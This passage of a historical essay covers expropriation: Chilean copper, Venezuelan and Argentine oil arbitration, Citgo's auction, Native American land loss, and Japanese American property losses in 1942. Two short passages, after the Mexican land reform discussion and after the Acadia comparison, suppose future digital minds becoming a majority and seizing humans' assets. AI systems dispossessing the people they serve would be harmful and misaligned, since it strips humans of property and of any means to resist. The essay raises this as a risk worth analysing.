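The US Export-Import Bank refused to finance Boeing jets for Chile's airline, and Washington opposed new loans from international lenders. President Nixon had ordered economic pressure on Chile before Allende took office, so the copper dispute explains only part of this hostility. In autumn 1972, Kennecott persuaded a Paris court to block payment for a cargo of copper from El Teniente, and it brought similar suits elsewhere in Europe.

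The military government that overthrew Allende in September 1973 settled with all three companies the next year. It agreed to pay Anaconda about $253 million, Kennecott $68 million and Cerro $42 million, much of it in notes due over several years. Part of the money paid for shares Chile had agreed to buy before 1971. The generals loathed almost everything Allende had done, but they kept the mines. They apparently wanted both the copper revenue and access to foreign credit, and they had to pay the companies to have both.

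### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, explained in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) why the terms of such investments rarely last. Before a company builds a mine, the government offers generous terms because it wants the company's money and skill, nobody knows whether the mine will be profitable, and the company can go elsewhere. Once the mine is running, the company cannot move it, local engineers have learned to operate it, and the original terms seem too generous. Vernon called this an "obsolescing bargain".

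Theodore Moran's *Multinational Corporations and the Politics of Dependence* (1974) describes how Kennecott prepared for nationalization in Chile. When the company sold Chile a majority stake in the El Teniente mine in 1967, it lent the proceeds back to the mine under a US government guarantee. It also signed long-term sales contracts with customers in Europe and Asia and raised money from foreign banks against those contracts. A government that took the mine without paying would then face angry customers and creditors on three continents. Allende took the mine anyway, but in early 1972, after Kennecott had a New York court freeze the accounts of Chilean state agencies, Chile agreed to honour most of the loan. Anaconda, which had made no such arrangements, was suing over unpaid notes at about the same time.

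The bargain can also work in an owner's favour when much remains to be built. In 2012 Argentina passed a law expropriating 51 percent of YPF, its largest oil company, from the Spanish firm Repsol. Repsol demanded $10.5 billion, and Spain restricted imports of Argentine biodiesel. Most of YPF's promise lay in Vaca Muerta, a shale formation that would take enormous foreign investment to develop, and Repsol threatened to sue anyone who helped develop it. Argentina gave Repsol bonds with a face value of $5 billion in 2014, which was quick for a dispute of this kind.

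### Venezuelan oil from 2007

Venezuela followed Vernon's sequence closely. In the 1990s it offered low royalties and taxes to foreign companies that would build plants to process the tar-like crude of the Orinoco Belt. By 2007 four projects were running, and oil cost about five times what it had in 1998. That February President Hugo Chávez issued Decree-Law 5,200, which required the state oil company, PDVSA, to hold at least 60 percent of each project. Chevron, Total, BP and Statoil accepted smaller shares. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips refused, and the state took over their interests.

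In January 2008, a London court froze up to $12 billion of PDVSA's assets at Exxon's request, but a judge lifted the order two months later. Exxon sought more than $10 billion in arbitration. One tribunal awarded it $908 million in 2011, of which Venezuela paid roughly $250 million after offsetting debts. Another awarded $1.6 billion in 2014, but a review committee annulled most of that, and a new tribunal granted only about $77 million more in 2023. The main issue in the dispute was a clause in the original contract that capped compensation.

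ConocoPhillips claimed about $30 billion and won $8.7 billion in 2019. It also won $2 billion in a separate case against PDVSA. It collected part of the smaller award by seizing PDVSA's oil and terminals in the Dutch Caribbean in 2018, which forced PDVSA to agree to a payment plan, but PDVSA paid less than $1 billion before it stopped.

The US government did fairly little about the seizures at the time. But in December 2025 President Trump demanded that Venezuela return oil and other assets he said it had stolen, and in January 2026 American forces captured Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro. Trump also gave other reasons, mainly drug trafficking, so the old oil claims explain the capture at most in part.

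### How owners win awards and collect them

An investor can bring a state to arbitration only if the state has consented, usually in a contract or an investment treaty. Many cases go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank group. Each side normally names one arbitrator, and a third presides. The tribunal decides whether the state broke its promise and, if so, what the investment was worth. The amount depends heavily on the valuation method. Book value counts what the owner spent, less depreciation, while a discounted cash flow valuation counts expected future profits, discounted to the present. For a good oilfield, the discounted cash flow figure can be many times higher than book value.

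Under the ICSID Convention of 1965, the losing state can ask a committee to annul the award on narrow grounds, but it has no ordinary appeal. Courts in every member state must treat the sum awarded as a final judgment of their own. The New York Convention of 1958 also requires member states' courts to enforce awards made outside ICSID, but with more exceptions.

Tribunals can't enforce their own awards, though, so the winner has to find property of the losing state in a country whose courts will allow its seizure. Embassies and central-bank reserves are mostly protected, so creditors look for commercial assets such as cargoes and shares in companies.

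Citgo, a large American oil refiner that PDVSA owns through a Delaware holding company, is the best asset that Venezuela's creditors have found to collect from. BIC Magazine's *US judge approves bid from Elliott affiliate for Citgo* traces the case back to Crystallex, a Canadian gold miner that went to court in Delaware in 2017 to collect an award against Venezuela. The court held that Venezuela controlled PDVSA so closely that the state's creditors could take PDVSA's shares in the holding company. ConocoPhillips and others joined the case, until fifteen creditors were waiting for the proceeds.

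Bloomberg Law's *Elliott Affiliate’s $6 Billion Citgo-Shares Bid Wins Auction* (2025) reports that Judge Leonard Stark approved a $5.89 billion bid for Citgo shares on 25 November 2025 from Amber Energy, an affiliate of the hedge fund Elliott. Mealey's *Judge Approves $5.8B Bid By Hedge Fund Subsidiary For Venezuelan Oil Assets* (2025) puts the awards and bond debts behind the auction at more than $22 billion. Eighteen years after the Orinoco seizures, the price would cover little more than a quarter of them. Stark had turned down a $7.9 billion offer from Gold Reserve, another miner with a claim. The Royal Gazette adds that the sale cannot close without a licence from the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers sanctions.

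A year later, the buyer had still not acquired Citgo. Law360's *3rd Circ. Questions Claims Of Bias In $6B Citgo Sale* reports that an appeal panel heard arguments in October 2026 that the sale should be overturned because of an appearance of bias, and that the panel sounded sceptical. Citgo's value had meanwhile recovered. Mann (2026) reports in *Miner Asks US Court to Reopen Citgo Auction* that Gold Reserve asked the Delaware court to cancel the sale and reopen the bidding, citing a bid of $12.13 billion. If the original price stands, Venezuela will have lost Citgo in something very like a forced sale.

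The US government has also held the creditors back. Holders of a defaulted PDVSA bond have a pledge over Citgo shares, and Law360's *2nd Circuit Rejects Venezuela's Bid To Void $3B In Bonds* reports that in October 2026 an appeal court in New York ruled that Venezuelan law should not block enforcement of nearly $3 billion of such debt. But OFAC has repeatedly postponed the bondholders' access to the shares since 2019, most recently until 18 December 2026, according to Farnetano (2026), in *OFAC frena embargo de Citgo hasta el 18 de diciembre de 2026*. After Maduro's capture, OFAC's *General License No. 52C* allowed American companies to do business with PDVSA again, with most payments going into accounts that the Treasury designates. It does not let anyone enforce a judgment or arbitral award against PDVSA's property. Washington protects American owners when that suits its policy, and in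 2026 it evidently wanted Venezuela's oil money for other purposes.

The minority shareholders of YPF have fared worse. Two investors, Petersen and Eton Park, argued that the company's bylaws obliged Argentina to offer to buy their shares as well when it took control. Judge Loretta Preska in New York awarded them about $16 billion in 2023, and later ordered Argentina to hand over its YPF shares. On 27 March 2026 an appeal court ruled against the investors by two votes to one, reversing Preska. MercoPress' *Argentina awaits the Supreme Court after the YPF case is closed* (2026) summarizes the majority's view that Argentine expropriation law rules out such claims. Because the American judges were applying Argentina's own law, suing abroad protected the shareholders much less than they had hoped.

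Burford Capital, which finances the litigation, has taken the case to the US Supreme Court, and Argentina filed its opposition on 2 December 2026. Perfil's *Argentina le pidió a la Corte de EE.UU. que no revise* (2026) reports that Burford has also opened an ICSID claim for $14.4 billion, and that the procedure usually takes five to ten years. By one count that Perfil cites, companies won 86 percent of the decided ICSID cases against Argentina. Argentina has still not paid a 2017 award, now worth $390 million, over its nationalization of the airline Aerolíneas Argentinas. This year US courts allowed the creditor to go after Argentine assets.

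### When governments nationalize

In *Expropriation as an Attempt to Control Foreign Firms in LDCs* (1984), the political scientist Stephen Kobrin counted takings of foreign firms in 79 developing countries from 1960 to 1979. He treated all the firms that a government took in one industry in one year as a single "act", and included forced sales, coerced contract changes and seizures outside the law as well as formal expropriation. He found 136 acts in the 1960s and 423 in the 1970s, with a peak of 83 in 1975 and a fall to 17 in 1979. Michael Minor extended the series in *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy* (1994), and found 16 acts from 1980 to 1986 and none from then until 1992.

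One reason for the fall is that many governments had already taken the mines and oilfields they most wanted. Kobrin's explanation was that officials had become better at taxing and regulating foreign firms and no longer needed to own them. If he is right, a capable state may let foreign owners keep their property because it can take most of the income anyway.

*Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) examines oil nationalizations around the world from 1960 to 2006. Its model has Olson's choice between seizing and taxing, but assumes that a private company runs an oilfield better than the state would. High oil prices raise the immediate gain from seizure, and weak institutions make it easier for a ruler to seize. As the model predicts, governments nationalized more often when oil prices were high and when few institutions constrained the executive,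 even in comparisons of each country with itself over time. Venezuela's 2007 nationalization fits this pattern well, but Mexico's in 1938 doesn't, since oil was not especially expensive and the fields were in decline.

### Whether lenders punished the takers

The timing of expropriations and debt defaults suggests that lenders did not treat a government's seizure of foreign companies as a sign that they were next. If they had, that government should have had to pay more to borrow. In *Sovereign Theft* (2010), Michael Tomz and Mark Wright found that expropriations and defaults came in different waves. Governments defaulted in large numbers in the 1930s and 1980s, and expropriated mostly in the 1960s and 1970s, when banks were lending freely to many of the same countries. If nationalizing had already destroyed a government's credit, it would have had little reason to keep paying its debts.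 In *Sovereign Defaults and Expropriations* (2012), Eden, Kraay and Qian found no short-run link between the two since the 1970s, although over the long run they tended to happen in the same countries.

This evidence is indirect, because neither pattern isolates a seizure's effect on the interest rate. Individual cases are also hard to interpret. Mexico had been in default on most of its foreign debt since 1914 and had little credit to lose. Chile suspended debt payments a few months after it took the mines. PDVSA sold $7.5 billion of bonds in April 2007, between the Orinoco decree and the takeover, but many of the buyers were Venezuelans who wanted a way around currency controls. On balance, the loss of trust among lenders looks small, and probably smaller than the Hull formula's defenders would have expected. Foreign banks could distinguish their own position from that of a seized mining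 company, and domestic investors could do so even more easily when a government took only foreign property.

### Owners with no protector outside

If lenders mostly did not react to nationalizations, governments must have had other reasons to pay compensation. Foreign owners could put direct pressure on the government that took their property. Their home governments controlled loans, markets and sometimes fleets, and the owners could turn to courts beyond the taker's reach. The taker usually also had cargoes, bank accounts or refineries abroad, or needed new investment. Paying compensation eased those pressures, but governments delayed it when they could. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a payment made nineteen years late costs the state about 40 percent of its face value, unless a tribunal adds interest and someone can make the state pay it.

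Mexico's land reform comes close to an experiment on how a foreign government's backing affects compensation, since Mexico took estates from both Americans and Mexicans. John Dwyer's *The Agrarian Dispute* (2008) recounts how Mexico began paying the American landowners in 1939 and agreed in 1941 to pay $40 million for the agrarian claims and other old American grievances. Mexican landowners were legally entitled to compensation too, but most got nothing, or bonds on which the government had stopped paying. The Americans were hardly more deserving, and many were absentee speculators, but they had the State Department to press their claims.

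Biological humans under a digital majority would be in the Mexican landowners' position if digital minds also governed every other country that mattered. No foreign court would freeze the taker's accounts, and no home government would offer the taker a loan to get a settlement. Humans whose savings had paid for the early data centres would also be like the investors in Vernon's bargain after the mine is finished, with nothing more to offer that the other side needed. Kennecott's precautions suggest a partial remedy, which is to bring in powerful digital minds as lenders or partners who would lose their own money if anyone took the humans' shares. This would work only as long as those partners could not be paid more to allow the taking than they would lose from it.

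## Native American land: treaties, removal and allotment

When the United States won its independence in 1783, the Native nations between the Appalachians and the Mississippi could still seek help from Britain and Spain. Britain kept forts around the Great Lakes, Spain held Florida, and either might arm a nation that the Americans treated badly. By the early 1820s Spain had given up Florida and Britain had abandoned its Native allies. The non-Native population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to about 38 million in 1870. Few historical cases come closer to a society in which a new and fast-growing population outnumbers the established owners. The newcomers took nearly all the land and held a treaty, statute or deed for most of it.

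### Purchase by treaty and the single buyer

American leaders at first bought Native land mainly because fighting for it was expensive. In King Philip's War of 1675–76, Native forces destroyed or damaged more than half of Plymouth Colony's towns, and about one in twelve of its adult men died. George Washington advised Congress in 1783 that an Indian war could gain nothing but land, which cost less to buy. Kades quotes many such statements in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* and concludes that colonial and American governments generally chose whatever method cost them least. The British signed no treaties in Tasmania, where there were far fewer Indigenous owners.

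Treaties did not keep settlers out. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* describes how the Kentucky militia murdered a Shawnee chief who had carried a copy of his treaty and an American flag to meet American intruders. In 1790 Congress declared any purchase of Native land invalid unless made by public treaty under federal authority.

The Supreme Court settled this rule in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823). One side claimed land in Illinois through purchases that private companies had made from the Illinois and Piankashaw tribes in 1773 and 1775. The other side had bought the land from the federal government, which had acquired it from the same tribes after those purchases. Chief Justice John Marshall ruled for the side that had bought from the government. He held that the tribes could occupy their land, but that European discovery had given the discovering government, and later the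 United States, the sole right to acquire it from them.

Kades uses a simple example to show how this affected prices. Suppose two speculators want two tracts, which they can resell to settlers for $3 an acre. If they agree not to compete, each buys one tract at 2 cents an acre and makes $2.98 an acre. If they compete, the price rises to $1 and each makes $2 an acre. But a speculator who breaks the agreement gets both tracts at $1 an acre and makes $2 an acre on each, or $4 in all, while the other gets nothing. Both have a reason to bid high, and the tribe gets fifty times as much. When only the government may buy, nobody can outbid it. These prices loosely follow the historical ones, since tribes often received about 2 cents an acre or less for land the government sold for a statutory minimum of $2.

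Kades argues that the government could have auctioned the land on the tribes' behalf and passed on the proceeds, which would also have prevented the fraud and overlapping claims that defenders could cite to justify the rule. That seems right, and it suggests that low prices were a large part of the rule's appeal. Although the rule took no land and only determined whose deeds American courts would recognize, it deprived the tribes of most of what they would have received in a competitive market.

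Native Americans could still refuse to sell their land, at least in the early years. But settlers brought disease and depleted the game, which steadily weakened them. Thomas Jefferson suggested encouraging Native Americans to run up debts they could pay only with land, which would have turned a lawful purchase into a forced sale.

### The removal of the Cherokee

The Indian Removal Act of 1830 let the president negotiate treaties in which tribes east of the Mississippi exchanged their land for land further west, and it let him pay for their move (Jenkins and Gray, 2023). It did not authorize anyone to expel a tribe, and it stated that it did not override existing treaties.

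The Cherokee had farms, a newspaper and an elected government, and prospectors had recently found gold on their land. Georgia put pressure on them by declaring its own laws in force there, surveying the territory and giving out the plots to its white citizens by lottery. The Cherokee sued, but in *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831) the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Chief Justice Marshall wrote that the Cherokee were a "domestic dependent nation", not a foreign state, and so could not bring their case directly to that court.

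In *Worcester v. Georgia* the following year, the court accepted the Cherokee position. Georgia had imprisoned Samuel Worcester, a missionary, for living on Cherokee land without a state licence, and the court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force there. President Andrew Jackson did nothing to make Georgia respect the ruling. The governor released Worcester in 1833, and the state kept handing out Cherokee land.

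In December 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed the Treaty of New Echota, which gave up all the nation's eastern land for $5 million and territory in what is now Oklahoma. The Cherokee government had not authorized them to sign. Its principal chief, John Ross, sent the Senate a protest with more than 15,000 names, close to the whole population, but the Senate ratified the treaty by one vote more than the required two-thirds. The treaty gave the Cherokee two years to leave, and most stayed. In 1838 soldiers and militia rounded them up at gunpoint, held them in camps and sent them west. About 4,000 died, by a common estimate.

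The seizure was legal on paper because the United States had a statute, a ratified treaty, a price and a deadline before any soldier moved. But it lacked the owners' consent, which is what distinguishes a treaty from an order. The Cherokee had used the law about as well as a weaker party can, and had won in the Supreme Court. The ruling did them little good because the officials responsible for enforcing it wanted the land themselves.

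### What removal cost and what the land earned

Congress had set aside $500,000 for removal. *'Unworthy Republic' Takes an Unflinching Look at Indian Removal in the 1830s*, a review of a book by the historian Claudio Saunt, reports that the government spent about $75 million, or 150 times as much. Garamond Agency's *Unworthy Republic* says the government sent 80,000 people west, which comes to more than $900 each in the money of the time. The army's long war against the Seminoles of Florida probably accounts for much of the overrun.

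Removal cost the federal government $75 million and took 40 percent of its spending in 1836, according to Saunt's figures, which Treuer reports in *The Ethnic Cleansing of Native Americans*. The government sold Native land for nearly $80 million over the 1830s, so it came out only about $5 million ahead. Saunt equates the $75 million with $1 trillion today, which must be a comparison with the size of the economy, because adjusting for consumer prices alone would give a few billion.

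Guive Assadi has called removal irrational, and on the treasury's figures it was at best a poor investment. In the earlier formula's terms, the enforcement cost consumed nearly all the proceeds. But the main beneficiaries were slaveholding planters and their lenders in New York, who profited from the cotton grown on the land. By the 1840s it was producing 160 million pounds, 16 percent of the national crop. The planters did not have to consider whether removal was worth its $75 million cost, because other people paid most of it.

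### Raid or trade

Anderson and McChesney's *Raid or Trade?* (1994) builds a general theory on this gap between those who pay for a war and those who gain from it. In its model, settlers and a tribe want the same land, and each side compares what it expects to get by fighting with what it could get by bargaining. Because a fight destroys lives and property, both sides can do better by agreeing on roughly the division they expect a fight to produce.

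Suppose the land is worth V to either side, and both expect the settlers to win a fight with probability p. Fighting would cost the settlers c and the tribe d. The settlers expect pV − c from a fight, so they will pay up to (1 − p)V + c to avoid one. The tribe expects (1 − p)V − d, so it will accept any price above that. The gap between these two prices is c + d, the combined cost of the fight. If negotiating and enforcing an agreement costs n, both sides can do better by bargaining than by fighting whenever c + d is greater than n.

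The invented figures below set V at 100, each side's cost of fighting at 20 and the cost of bargaining at 25.

| | Settlers pay at most | Tribe accepts at least | Gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both expect settlers to win with probability 0.7 | 50 | 10 | 40 | Trade |
| Both expect settlers to win with probability 0.9 | 30 | −10 | 40 | Trade at a lower price |
| Settlers expect 0.7, but the tribe gives itself 0.5 | 50 | 30 | 20 | Fight |
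| Both expect 0.7, but taxpayers bear 19 of the settlers' 20 | 31 | 10 | 21 | Fight |

Wars here come from disagreement about who would win, from high bargaining costs, or from someone else paying for the soldiers. Greater military strength alone does not cause one. In the second row, the tribe expects to lose a fight and would give up the land for nothing to avoid it, so the settlers can get it very cheaply by treaty. In the last row, the settlers bear only 1 of their own side's cost of 20, so they prefer a fight that costs 40 in total to a bargain that would cost 25.

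A standing army moves settlers towards the last row. When settlers had to fight in their own militia, they bore much of the burden themselves. Taxpayers everywhere pay for a professional army, and its officers may want wars to gain promotion and larger budgets.

The timing of treaties and battles broadly fits. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, quoting a summary by the columnist John Tierney, reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War battles soared while treaties ceased. Birzer (2017), in *Terry Anderson’s SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)*, cites estimates from Anderson's later book that associate the Mexican War of the 1840s with almost 11 more battles a year and the Civil War with about 25 more.

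These figures do not show that the army caused the change. The frontier reached the Great Plains in the same decades, and The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* points out that the boundaries of nations that followed the bison were harder to establish, which made bargaining more difficult. A larger army may also have recorded small skirmishes that earlier militias did not. The government expelled the Cherokee years before the Mexican War, using regular troops as well as militia.

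The theory also has a logical gap, because under the rule in *M'Intosh* the federal government paid for treaties too, so settlers shifted that cost onto taxpayers along with the cost of war. The theory holds only if settlers still gained more from war than from treaties after both subsidies. That may well be true, since a treaty often left the tribe with a reservation that settlers also wanted.

*Trade or raid* (Candela and Geloso, 2020) tests the cost-shifting argument on a case where no army was available. French colonists in Acadia, around the Bay of Fundy, lived beside the Mi'kmaq for more than a century with practically no violence. France and Britain alternately claimed the region and gave its settlers almost no military help, so anyone who started a fight would have had to pay for it. Quebec, by contrast, had only 3,215 colonists in 1665 when the French Crown sent 1,200 soldiers, and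 the whole empire paid for their campaign against the Mohawks. The comparison is suggestive, but the Acadians also had less reason to fight over land, because they made many of their farms by draining tidal marshes.

If the theory is even partly right, a digital majority might be willing to use force even when the total cost of enforcement is high. A small group of digital minds might push for seizure if it expected to receive the assets while everyone else paid for the police.

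### Force inside the bargain

Two studies support the prediction in the second row of the table. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, examined the terms of treaties and concluded that the government used its superior military strength to reduce the prices it paid for land. Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, converted about 600 treaties and later agreements from 1784 to 1911 into machine-readable text, compared their language with software, and used well-known examples to place each document on a scale from lenient to harsh. The terms became harsher in the 1820s, while the tribes were losing power relative to the United States. The terms changed little after Congress abolished treaty-making in 1871.

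Spirling concludes that particular institutions make little difference to a weak party facing overwhelming power. But his measure covers only what the documents promised. The government broke many treaties, and a lenient treaty that it broke could leave a tribe worse off than a harsh one that it kept.

Kades argues that "raid" or "trade" is a false choice. American negotiators bribed chiefs, got some leaders drunk, dealt with factions that had no right to sell, and staged displays of military strength. They usually bluffed first and made threats if that failed. Georgia's governor said openly in 1830 that treaties were a way to get land from "savage people" without bloodshed. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains notes that after 1812, poverty and pressure from settlers usually left a tribe no option but to sell.

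This is a serious objection to counting treaties as peaceful exchange. It is a weaker objection to the theory, which assumes that each side bargains knowing the other could fight, and predicts that the weaker side will get a bad price. A robber who gets a wallet by showing a gun has also avoided a fight. But the word "trade" is misleading if readers take it to mean that the sellers were willing.

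Stuart Banner's *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005) is probably the best guide to how voluntary the land sales were. Banner finds that the transactions ranged from sales both sides wanted to plain theft, and moved towards theft as settlers gained power. Early colonists mostly treated Native people as the owners of their land and bought it from them, but by the 1820s American lawyers regarded them as only occupants. In Banner's account, the settlers' greatest power was to write the rules for the sales, including who could buy, which signatures counted and which courts would hear a complaint.

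### The end of treaties and the division of the reservations

In 1851 federal agents signed 18 treaties in which Native nations in California gave up most of the state but reserved about 8.5 million acres. California's senators opposed the treaties because some of the reserved land held gold. The Senate refused to ratify them and kept them secret for half a century. The nations lost the reserved land as well as the land they had ceded.

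In 1871 Congress ended treaty-making with Native American tribes. The House of Representatives resented having to fund agreements that only the Senate could approve, so it secured a clause in a spending bill declaring that the United States would no longer recognize any tribe as an independent power with which it could make a treaty. From then on the government acquired land through statutes, presidential orders and agreements that Congress could alter.

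The General Allotment Act of 1887, known as the Dawes Act, broke up the reservations. Many of its supporters believed that private ownership would turn Native Americans into prosperous farmers. The act gave the head of each family 160 acres and other members of the tribe smaller plots. The government declared the leftover land "surplus", paid the tribe for it, often at a low price, and opened it to settlers.

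At first this required the tribe's agreement. An 1867 treaty required three-quarters of adult Kiowa and Comanche men to sign before the tribes could lose any more land. Congress opened their reservation without enough valid signatures, and in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override the treaty.

Tribes held about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended allotment. *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples*, by Farrell, Burow and colleagues, cites the usual figure of 90 million acres for the loss. Roughly 60 million acres were surplus (unallotted) land. Most of the rest, around 27 million acres, had been the private property of individual Native Americans, who lost about two-thirds of all the land allotted to them.

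To protect the allotted plots, the government held each one in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell or mortgage it and the county could not tax it. Congress then removed the protection in stages. A 1902 law let heirs sell the plots they inherited. The Burke Act of 1906 let the Secretary of the Interior end the trust early for any owner he considered "competent". From 1917, officials ended the trust for thousands of owners who had not asked for this, often on the grounds that they had some white ancestry.

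Owners with full title had to pay property tax in cash. Many had little, and the county sold their land when they fell behind. Others mortgaged their plots to buy tools, seed or food and lost the land when they could not repay. Many sold their land, often for a fraction of its value and sometimes without being able to read the deed. In Oklahoma, where Congress divided the land of the Cherokee and four neighbouring nations under separate laws, county judges appointed local white men as guardians of Native children. Angie Debo's *And Still the Waters Run* (1940) documents that many of these guardians sold or leased the children's land for their own profit.

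Allotment needed almost no soldiers. Each step left a proper record, and the last was often an ordinary sale or tax auction. The Dawes Act made this possible by moving land from tribes, which could hire lawyers and refuse to sell, to tens of thousands of individuals who had to deal with tax collectors and lenders alone. Human shareholders who each held a small stake under a tax code written by someone else would be in a similar position.

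### What compensation restored

Farrell and colleagues compared the land each tribe held in the earliest records with what it holds today. Adding up every tribe's territory gives a loss of 98.9 percent, but this counts shared areas more than once. Grist reports that the historical total came to more than 21 million square miles, about seven times the area of the contiguous United States. Counting each area only once gives a loss of 93.9 percent, which is the better figure for the land as a whole. It is still approximate, because the researchers counted an entire modern county if a tribe had held any part of it. They also found that 42.1 percent of the tribes have no recognized land, and that present-day tribal land is less likely to lie above oil and gas.

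The government paid for much of this land. The Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, citing Anderson and McChesney, puts the total by the twentieth century at about $800 million. According to Bunk's *The True Story of the Louisiana Purchase Is One of Plunder*, by 2012 the United States had paid Native nations much more for land in the territory it bought from France in 1803 than historians had assumed, but still far less than the land was worth.

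For a long time a tribe could not sue over a treaty unless Congress passed a special law to allow it. In 1946 Congress set up the Indian Claims Commission, which awarded about $818 million before it closed in 1978. The commission could not return land. It valued each tract at the date of the taking and could deduct some of what the government had since spent on the tribe. It usually added no interest, though at 4 percent a year a dollar owed in 1850 would have grown to about $50 by 1950.

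Tribes could claim interest if the government had taken their property in violation of the Constitution, but this depended on whether their land counted as property. Singer's *Indian Title* contrasts two rulings on that question. In 1835, a court wrote that the Native right of occupancy was as sacred as white people's full ownership. In *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court held that the right was "not a property right". Under the 1955 decision, the Constitution required the government to pay for a tribe's title only if Congress had formally recognized it.

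The *Cobell* lawsuit over the aftermath of allotment ended in a $3.4 billion settlement in 2009. As the owners of trust plots died, their heirs had inherited smaller and smaller shares, and the government could not account for the rents and royalties it had collected for them. Part of the settlement went directly to the account holders. The government used about $1.9 billion to buy fragmented shares from willing sellers and transfer them to the tribes. The tribes recovered the equivalent of nearly 3 million acres, or about 3 percent of the land they had lost through allotment.

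A few tribes have insisted on getting their land back rather than taking money for it. Taos Pueblo in New Mexico refused payment for its sacred Blue Lake, and in 1970 Congress returned the lake with 48,000 acres around it. The Sioux have held out for longer. An 1868 treaty guaranteed them the Black Hills of South Dakota. After prospectors found gold there, Congress cut off the Sioux's food rations until they gave up the hills, and in 1877 it took the hills by statute with the signatures of only about a tenth of the adult men. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million for the land plus a century of interest, about $105 million in all. The Sioux refused the money because accepting it would mean agreeing to the sale. It remains unclaimed in a government account and has grown to more than $1 billion.

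## Japanese Americans: forced removal and property lost by sale

Executive Order 9066, which President Franklin Roosevelt signed on 19 February 1942, let military commanders exclude "any or all persons" from areas they designated. It named no property, whereas the treaty that removed the Cherokee had named the land the United States wanted. By August the army had removed more than 110,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them American citizens, and it went on to hold them in inland camps. The order did not require them to give up their farms, shops or boats, but they still lost much of what they owned, first through hurried private sales and then through theft and neglect while they were away.

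### The alien land laws

Federal law did not let immigrants from Japan become citizens. California's Alien Land Law of 1913 barred aliens ineligible for citizenship from owning farmland and limited their leases to three years. Voters tightened the law in 1920. Many immigrants put land in the names of their American-born children, according to the National Coalition for Redress/Reparations' *Economic Losses* (1984).

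In the 1920s the state attorney general sued to take such land by escheat, the procedure that transfers property without a lawful owner to the state. Many families lost farms this way, according to *The Wartime Handling of Evacuee Property*, a 1946 report by the War Relocation Authority, which ran the camps. The suits died down after a county court ruled in 1928 that an immigrant father could buy land in good faith for his citizen child.

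By 1940 Japanese families ran 6,118 farms in the three coastal states. These were about 2 percent of the farms there, but their land was worth an average of $280 an acre, compared with $38 for farms generally, because the families grew vegetables and berries intensively. In California they grew 90 percent of the strawberries and 75 percent of the celery. Most of them were tenants, partly because of the land laws, so much of their wealth was in leases, equipment and standing crops. A tenant who goes away for three years loses the lease and the harvest and, unlike an owner, has no land to come back to.

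### Days to sell

After the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the government froze the bank accounts of Japanese nationals, put guards on their businesses and arrested many heads of families. A week later it allowed people with no other income to withdraw $100 a month (Taylor 1983, *The Federal Reserve Bank and the Relocation of the Japanese in 1942*). Many families therefore had little cash and no one with experience to handle a sale.

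The fishing families of Terminal Island, in Los Angeles harbour, had to leave first, on 48 hours' notice. Henry Murakami, who was already in custody in North Dakota, owned nets worth $22,000. His wife, who was pregnant and had four children with her, could carry only clothing. Murakami never found out what happened to the nets, the furniture or the car.

Forty years later, other families told the federal Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians that they had had between four days and two weeks' notice. The commission's report, *Personal Justice Denied*, collects their accounts of the sales. A farmer sold a tractor for $75 a few months after paying about $750 for it. A woman with a 26-room hotel received one offer, $500, and took it three days later in tears. Some buyers worked in teams. The first men posed as FBI agents and warned a family that it was about to be removed,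 and a few hours later others came and offered to buy the furniture.

Officials told farmers to keep cultivating their crops until they left and treated neglect as sabotage, so farmers could not cut their losses by abandoning the crops. One man asked for an extra 24 hours to pick his strawberries. When officials refused, he ploughed the crop under, and the FBI arrested him.

These were forced sales. The state used force only against the owners, not their property, but it set a deadline that every buyer knew. Carey McWilliams, a California state official, warned Congress in early March that without great care the coast would repeat what had happened in Germany, where Jewish owners had also sold under pressure.

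### Federal custody

The army knew this might happen. The day after Roosevelt signed the order, Assistant Secretary of War John McCloy told the commanding general, John DeWitt, that the army must protect the property if local police could not. DeWitt's staff did not plan the removal extensively until 10 March. Meanwhile, a congressional committee had asked for a property custodian. The Treasury replied that transferring the property to the government would only complicate matters, but a week later it assigned the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco to help owners. The Farm Security Administration, which normally lent to poor farmers, took responsibility for the farms.

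Both agencies could freeze a property to stop a creditor or buyer from taking advantage of the owner. The bank never did so, and the War Relocation Authority found that the farm agency had done so once. The bank's instructions told staff to freeze property only if the removal would otherwise be delayed or someone was clearly exploiting the owner. Federal Reserve History's *The Federal Reserve's Interactions with Japanese Americans during WWII* is more favorable to the bank, reporting that the threat of a freeze alone persuaded several creditors to settle on fairer terms. That is probably true of the cases that reached the bank, whose staff interviewed about 10,600 people. But much of the damage was done before its offices opened, and Taylor concludes from the bank's files that it put speed ahead of preventing owners' losses.

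The bank offered warehouse space at the owner's risk and without insurance. It parked cars in open fields, where they visibly deteriorated, and then offered to sell them to the army. The bank received 1,905 cars. The army bought 1,469 of them and later moved to requisition the last 117.

Most families left their goods with friends or in churches, sheds and empty shops. Thieves broke in, some caretakers sold what they were guarding, and some tenants stopped paying rent. One Seattle family came home to find its apartment house facing foreclosure for three years of unpaid tax. The War Relocation Authority, which took over responsibility for the property in August 1942, complained that local police showed little interest in vandalism or even arson.

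A stronger custodian might not have helped Japanese Americans. In Canada, an official custodian took charge of Japanese Canadians' property, supposedly to protect it, and began selling it in 1943 without the owners' consent. The American government left owners exposed to private buyers, but most owners who did not sell kept title to their property.

### Estimates of the losses

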